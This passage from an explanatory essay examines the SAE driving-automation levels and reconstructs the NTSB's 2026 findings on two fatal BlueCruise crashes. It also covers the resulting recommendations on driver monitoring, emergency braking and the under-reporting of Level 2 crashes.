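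Counting interventions on public roads would be cheaper, but the count would miss failures that drivers didn't catch and include times when they stepped in unnecessarily. Koopman warns that disengagement counts can make testing less safe, because safety drivers who want good numbers may hesitate to take over. Makers of Level 2 cars could be similarly tempted to keep interventions low if buyers compared the cars by intervention rate.

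### The costs of change

All of these proposals compete with a vocabulary already in use. SAE International (2021) lists "clarity and stability in communications" among the purposes of J3016, and any replacement would give up some of that stability. Many US state laws apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5 by name, and the ISO text is based on J3016. Any contract that specifies a level would need a new definition or a conversion table. Using two scales at once can also be worse than using one imperfect scale, as the conflict between BASt's and Koopman's uses of "automated" suggests. According to Warg and colleagues, none of the alternatives had become as widely accepted as the SAE levels by 2023.

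Replacing the levels would be less disruptive for the words that drivers see. Kim and colleagues checked owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Nissan and others, and found that the manuals used each maker's own feature names and left out the SAE levels. Makers would therefore not have to remove the levels from these manuals to adopt a plainer public vocabulary. The experts in their workshop also reported that carmakers and policymakers often start with the levels, then switch to specific features when they design a car or draft a rule. The workshop had only seven experts, all based in Europe, but if they are right, the levels matter less to detailed engineering than their prominence suggests.

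Kim and colleagues favour two layers, with detailed categories for experts and a few driving modes for everyone else. They compare this to biology, where most people need only know that an animal is a small cat, while a specialist wants the species. The expert layer would separate what the system can do, and where, from what the human has to do, so it could show differences in capability between two cars that give the human the same role. They admit that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is difficult.

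Koopman also wants to keep J3016 for engineers and use other terms for the public and legislators. His Level 2+ rule would require the smallest change to the law, since a bill that already uses the levels would need little more than one new definition. Regulators could measure supervisability without replacing the levels. They could keep calling both cars Level 2 and require each maker to publish how often drivers in its tests failed to catch the car's mistakes.

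## Crash investigations and rules on supervision, 2024 to 2026

Until carmakers publish such figures, some of the most detailed evidence of how supervision fails will come from crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates serious transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes from early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people.

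Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode, and both had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. Koopman argued in 2021 that Level 2 needs effective driver monitoring. These cars had the kind he thought most promising, so the crashes help test how effective it is.

### What BlueCruise left to the driver

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 miles per hour on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. On other roads they must hold the wheel, and the system works at up to 113 miles per hour. They have to watch the road in both modes.

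Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 miles per hour, it would not slow down for any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Sensors can mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for a stopped car, and Ford was worried about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic. It told the NTSB that it believed the rest of the industry weighed false alarms in much the same way.

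This is a defensible trade-off, but it left the driver and the emergency brakes to deal with stopped vehicles on fast roads. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but didn't mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver could have read all of it without learning which hazard most needed watching for. SAE would not count this as a system failure.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that, according to the manual, could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach. It brakes only if the combined radar and camera data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary car at night and at high speed.

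The camera on the steering column checked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car showed a message and sounded a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds after the message. If the driver still did not look up, the car would give a continuous sound and a vibration, then brake to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop. But the five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking ahead, even for 0.2 seconds.

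### San Antonio: two warnings, no response

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit. The NTSB calculated that an approaching driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away.

The Ford was doing 74.7 miles per hour, above the limit of 70. At the Ford's speed, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

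| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the Honda | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3,200 feet, if the speed was constant | Message and chime, after at least 5 seconds looking away |
| 8 | 880 feet | Message and chime again, after at least 5 more seconds looking away |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 550 to 390 feet | Eyes on the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 390 to 350 feet | Eyes on the road |
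| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 to 175 feet | Eyes on the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 to 130 feet | Eyes on the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 to 20 feet | Eyes on the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 20 to 0 feet | Eyes on the road |

The Ford's driver never braked or steered, and neither did the car's safety systems. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had minor injuries, and the Honda's driver died.

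In the last five seconds he looked at the road for a total of one second. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. Each of his glances at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices. The longest lasted 1.6 seconds.

The glances at the road were probably too short to be useful. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched very brief clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could spot hazards in less than half a second. When only one clip in a hundred did, they missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A stopped car on a nearly empty motorway is a similarly rare event, like the signals Mackworth's radar operators had to detect.

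By a rough calculation, the Ford's driver looked up too late to stop before hitting the Honda. On a dry road, with the braking force that the NTSB assumes elsewhere in its report, the Ford needed about 210 feet to stop, so he had to brake at least 1.9 seconds before impact. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. With the same response time, he had to see the Honda about 3.9 seconds before impact. He was looking at the screen then and did not look up until 0.3 seconds later, when he could still have swerved, or braked and hit the Honda more slowly.

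The second alert came early enough to give the driver about four seconds to look up, realise that the car ahead was not moving and start to respond. Neither alert escalated, so he presumably looked up each time, and then he went back to the screen. The monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it to, but it did not prevent the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and knew how BlueCruise worked, so he probably didn't crash because he misunderstood his role. But some people also crash while looking at navigation screens when driving by hand, and the car's data cannot show whether he would have looked up sooner without BlueCruise.

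A few seconds earlier, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control had come upon the same Honda. She changed lanes quickly and narrowly missed it. An attentive driver could evidently avoid the Honda, but one case doesn't show how often other drivers would have done so.

It is also unclear whether the Ford ever detected the Honda. The module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why.

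### Philadelphia: eyes on the road

The driver in the second crash was drunk. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, though how recently is unclear. She would have been dangerous in any car, so her crash provides very little evidence of how well a sober person can supervise automation.

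At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford traveling at 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. Both of the stopped drivers died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

The monitoring system warned the Ford's driver 26 seconds before impact for looking away, and three seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. Throughout the final five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her as attentive with high confidence.

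An image the camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone. Investigators later put a driver in a similar position in a parked Mach-E and found that the system could classify looking at a phone as looking at the road. The NTSB considers it likely that she was using her phone, but this is an inference, because her phone records show no call or text at that moment and investigators never had access to the phone. Alcohol alone could explain why a driver looking straight at a stopped car did nothing.

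This time the Ford stored what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact they were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. They then detected no vehicle for about a second. They picked up the Elantra as a stationary object 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away, but with a confidence level of 0, and emergency braking requires a level of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late to help.

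The NTSB says that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react at the speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The curve of the road gave a clear view of at least 524 feet, which a car covers in almost eight seconds at that speed. At the Ford's 72 miles per hour, it takes about five seconds, which left much less time to react. The Genesis may have blocked some of that view, but the Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data, too little to tell for how long. The driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

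### How the monitoring failed

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds at most speeds recorded, possibly less because of traffic |
| Last alert for looking away | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze, last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the screen, 1 on the road | On the road throughout |
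| Monitoring system's rating | Attentive | Attentive |
| Collision warning | Unknown; the module that stores it failed | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Emergency braking | Switched on, did not act | Switched on, did not act |
| Driver's braking or steering | None | None |
| Driver's condition | No sign of intoxication | Intoxicated |

In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's gaze correctly, but the rule Ford applied to the measurements was flawed. A rule that added up short glances could have classified four seconds out of five spent looking at a screen as inattention, and Ford could make that change without inventing new technology.

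The Philadelphia failure is harder to fix. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held in front of it, so no rule about glances would have helped. Better phone detection might have helped, if the driver was using one. Ford had not designed the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment, and even accurate gaze tracking may miss intoxication, because an intoxicated driver may still be looking at the road.

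Neither crash clearly repeats what happened on Volvo's test track, where sober drivers watched an object in plain view and waited for the car to respond to it. The BlueCruise crashes are strong evidence that a camera alone does not make monitoring effective, but much weaker evidence about drivers who are watching the road.

### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed two contributing factors, the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the position of the Honda, whose driver had a blood alcohol level above 0.3. In Philadelphia, it attributed the failure to impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction and misuse of the system. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure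 to integrate its speed-limit technology properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

That technology reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the cruise control to match, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. They can also set it to run 20 miles per hour over the limit, which would have let the Ford enter the work zone at 65.

Neither statement of probable cause mentions the monitoring system, although several of the report's findings concern its weaknesses. Someone who read only those statements might see the drivers as what Elish calls moral crumple zones. In the rest of the report, the NTSB spreads responsibility more widely. It describes the Level 2 driver's job as monitoring automation and says that decades of research have shown people to be poorly suited to it. This is close to the critics' argument, though the NTSB never asks SAE to change its levels.

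Its recommendations are about design and oversight. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring on every new car capable of Level 2 that would, at a minimum:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over time;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it;
- time its alerts so as to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to tighten the speed tolerance. Drivers could turn off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, though neither of these drivers had. The NTSB also wanted Level 2 cars to record what their automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

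The most ambitious request went to the Department of Transportation, for guidelines on how to build Level 2 systems, including a maximum speed based on what the whole system can handle and designs that keep drivers engaged. Some research supports the second idea. The NTSB cites work in which drivers were more engaged when the system shared the steering with them and, as a result, kept to the lane less precisely. It also cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later version of a system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same maker. This supports Koopman's claim that supervision gets worse as automation improves better than any evidence he offered himself, though the study measured what drivers did and not how many hazards they missed.

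NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued for regulation in the press release on the two crashes, NTSB (2026): "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology." In letters dated 14 April, NTSB (2026) asked the department, NHTSA and Ford to report within 90 days what they had done or planned to do.

### The earlier Tesla investigations

The agency had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot. It investigated fatal crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Mountain View, California, in 2018 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, as well as a crash in Culver City, California. In each case, the probable cause determined by the NTSB included inattention or distraction due to overreliance on the automation. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Walter Huang, who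 died in the Mountain View crash that Canellas and Haga wrote about, had been playing a game on his phone. These Teslas used pressure on the steering wheel to gauge attention. The agency asked six carmakers to develop a better method and to prevent their systems from working on roads the systems were not designed for. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet sell a Level 2 car. Its BlueCruise system later met both requests in part, by using a camera to monitor the driver and by restricting hands-free driving to approved motorways.

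### The missing American standard

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring at Level 2. In its 2026 report, the NTSB closed its recommendation to SAE, classifying the outcome as unacceptable with no response received. NHTSA officials had told investigators that SAE showed a lack of interest in taking part.

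This is NHTSA's account, relayed by the NTSB, and SAE may see the matter differently. NHTSA had said in 2020 that two SAE committees were examining monitoring. But the episode weakens one defence of J3016, Wendling's point that guidance on monitoring belonged to a different committee from hers. That division of work is fair if the other committee produces a standard, but six years after the request, the NTSB still saw an urgent need for one in the United States.

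SAE's levels have also influenced which systems federal guidance covers. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, and according to the NTSB they deal only with Levels 3 to 5. That left Level 2 without federal guidelines, although it depends most on human supervision and is the level ordinary people are most likely to own. More than half of the 2023 models from the largest carmakers were capable of Level 2.

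NHTSA has done more about emergency braking. A rule it issued in May 2024 will apply to most new cars from September 2029. In both daylight and darkness, a car will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90. If the Philadelphia driver had been going 45 in a car that met this rule, its brakes should have prevented the crash.

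The rule guarantees less protection at speeds like that of the San Antonio crash, because it does not specify how much a car must slow down. In an NTSB example, a car that began braking from 74 miles per hour, with just enough distance to stop from 62, would hit the obstacle at about 39. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent at 74 miles per hour and under 1 percent at 39.

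This approach relies less on the driver. Bainbridge had recommended it for failures that leave a person only seconds to respond, such as when a stopped car appears from behind another. Better braking would relieve the driver of one supervisory duty, but the driver would still have to watch for other errors a Level 2 system can make, such as steering out of its lane.

Regulators have been slow to address the separate problem of impaired drivers. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule requiring new cars to have technology that detects or prevents drunk driving, with the final version due by November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline. Its published plan gave November 2026 as the date for finishing its analysis of public comments, but gave no date for a rule.

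### European thresholds, applied to San Antonio

Europe already has requirements for monitoring. The European Union made systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction compulsory on new models in 2024 and on all new cars from July 2026, whether a person or the automation is steering. Euro NCAP goes into more detail. Its criteria are not law, but a car needs eye tracking to earn its top rating. The NTSB compares them with the system in the two Fords:

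| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Could miss it | Must detect it |

The three-second limit would have triggered the second warning two seconds sooner, when the Ford was about 220 feet further from the Honda. The extra time might have saved the Honda's driver if the Ford's driver had used it.

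The rule on repeated glances might also have triggered a warning. In the 30 seconds before impact he had looked away for at least ten. The car's data show about one second at the end of the first long look, another five before the second alert, and four of the final five seconds. (The NTSB's total of 14 to 20 seconds includes all of the first long look, most of which came before those 30 seconds began.) At the minimum of ten seconds, he would have reached the threshold at about the moment he hit the Honda. The warning would have come earlier if he also looked at the screen during the parts of those 30 seconds for which no record survives, but the count would have restarted if he looked ahead for two seconds at any point.

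A well-timed warning helps only if it changes what the driver does next. This driver received two warnings within half a minute and went back to the navigation screen after both. A maker could respond to repeated warnings by slowing the car or withdrawing the feature for the rest of the trip. There would need to be evidence that withdrawing it makes driving safer, because the driver would still be following the navigation screen while steering by hand.

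### What the ratings missed

American buyers can consult IIHS, which began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in 2024. Its tests check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects the driver holding an object like a phone, and how well it resists attempts to defeat the monitoring. Consumer Reports has its own ratings. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, according to the NTSB, but they disagreed about some cars.

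A system can earn a good comparative rating despite serious weaknesses if its competitors are worse. Emergency braking tests had a similar limitation. The 2022 Mach-E did well in them, but IIHS tested braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, the US government at 25, and Euro NCAP at about 50. None of the three had tested the situation in which these two cars failed. IIHS has since raised its top test speed to 43 mph. Euro NCAP now also tests how a car's cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 80 mph, fast enough to reveal a design limit like Ford's 65 mph.

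These ratings test the equipment that is supposed to keep drivers attentive, not whether drivers notice the car's mistakes. Testing equipment is much cheaper than testing hundreds of people, and a buyer can reasonably prefer a car that does well. But it is an assumption that good equipment leads to good supervision, and the San Antonio crash shows one way that assumption can fail.

### Why miles alone do not make a crash rate

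A carmaker has to know about crashes before it can convincingly answer these criticisms by citing how many miles its customers have driven with the system on and how few have died. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required makers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for instance if an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. But a maker can report only the crashes it has heard about. Ford's cars sent the company data about how customers used BlueCruise, but not about whether an airbag had deployed. By the end of 2025 Ford had submitted 35 reports. Tesla had submitted 2,439, about 85 percent of the total for all makers, and most of Tesla's reports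 began with data transmitted by the cars.

The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems could explain such a large gap, and concludes that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably under-reported. Ranking makers by the number of reports would therefore penalise the company best able to learn of crashes. Some reported crashes also involve no failure of supervision, because a crash can meet the reporting criteria even when another driver hits the car from behind.

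If a hypothetical system had covered a billion miles and its maker knew of 20 serious crashes but had missed another 20, the true crash rate would be double the one the maker calculated. Even a complete count would need adjusting for road type, as Goodall did with Tesla's figures, because hands-free BlueCruise works only on motorways.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect the two figures needed to calculate a crash rate, crashes and miles driven with the automation on, in a standard format. In 2026 the NTSB closed that request, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. It then requested better records of what the automation was doing in each crash, without mentioning miles driven.
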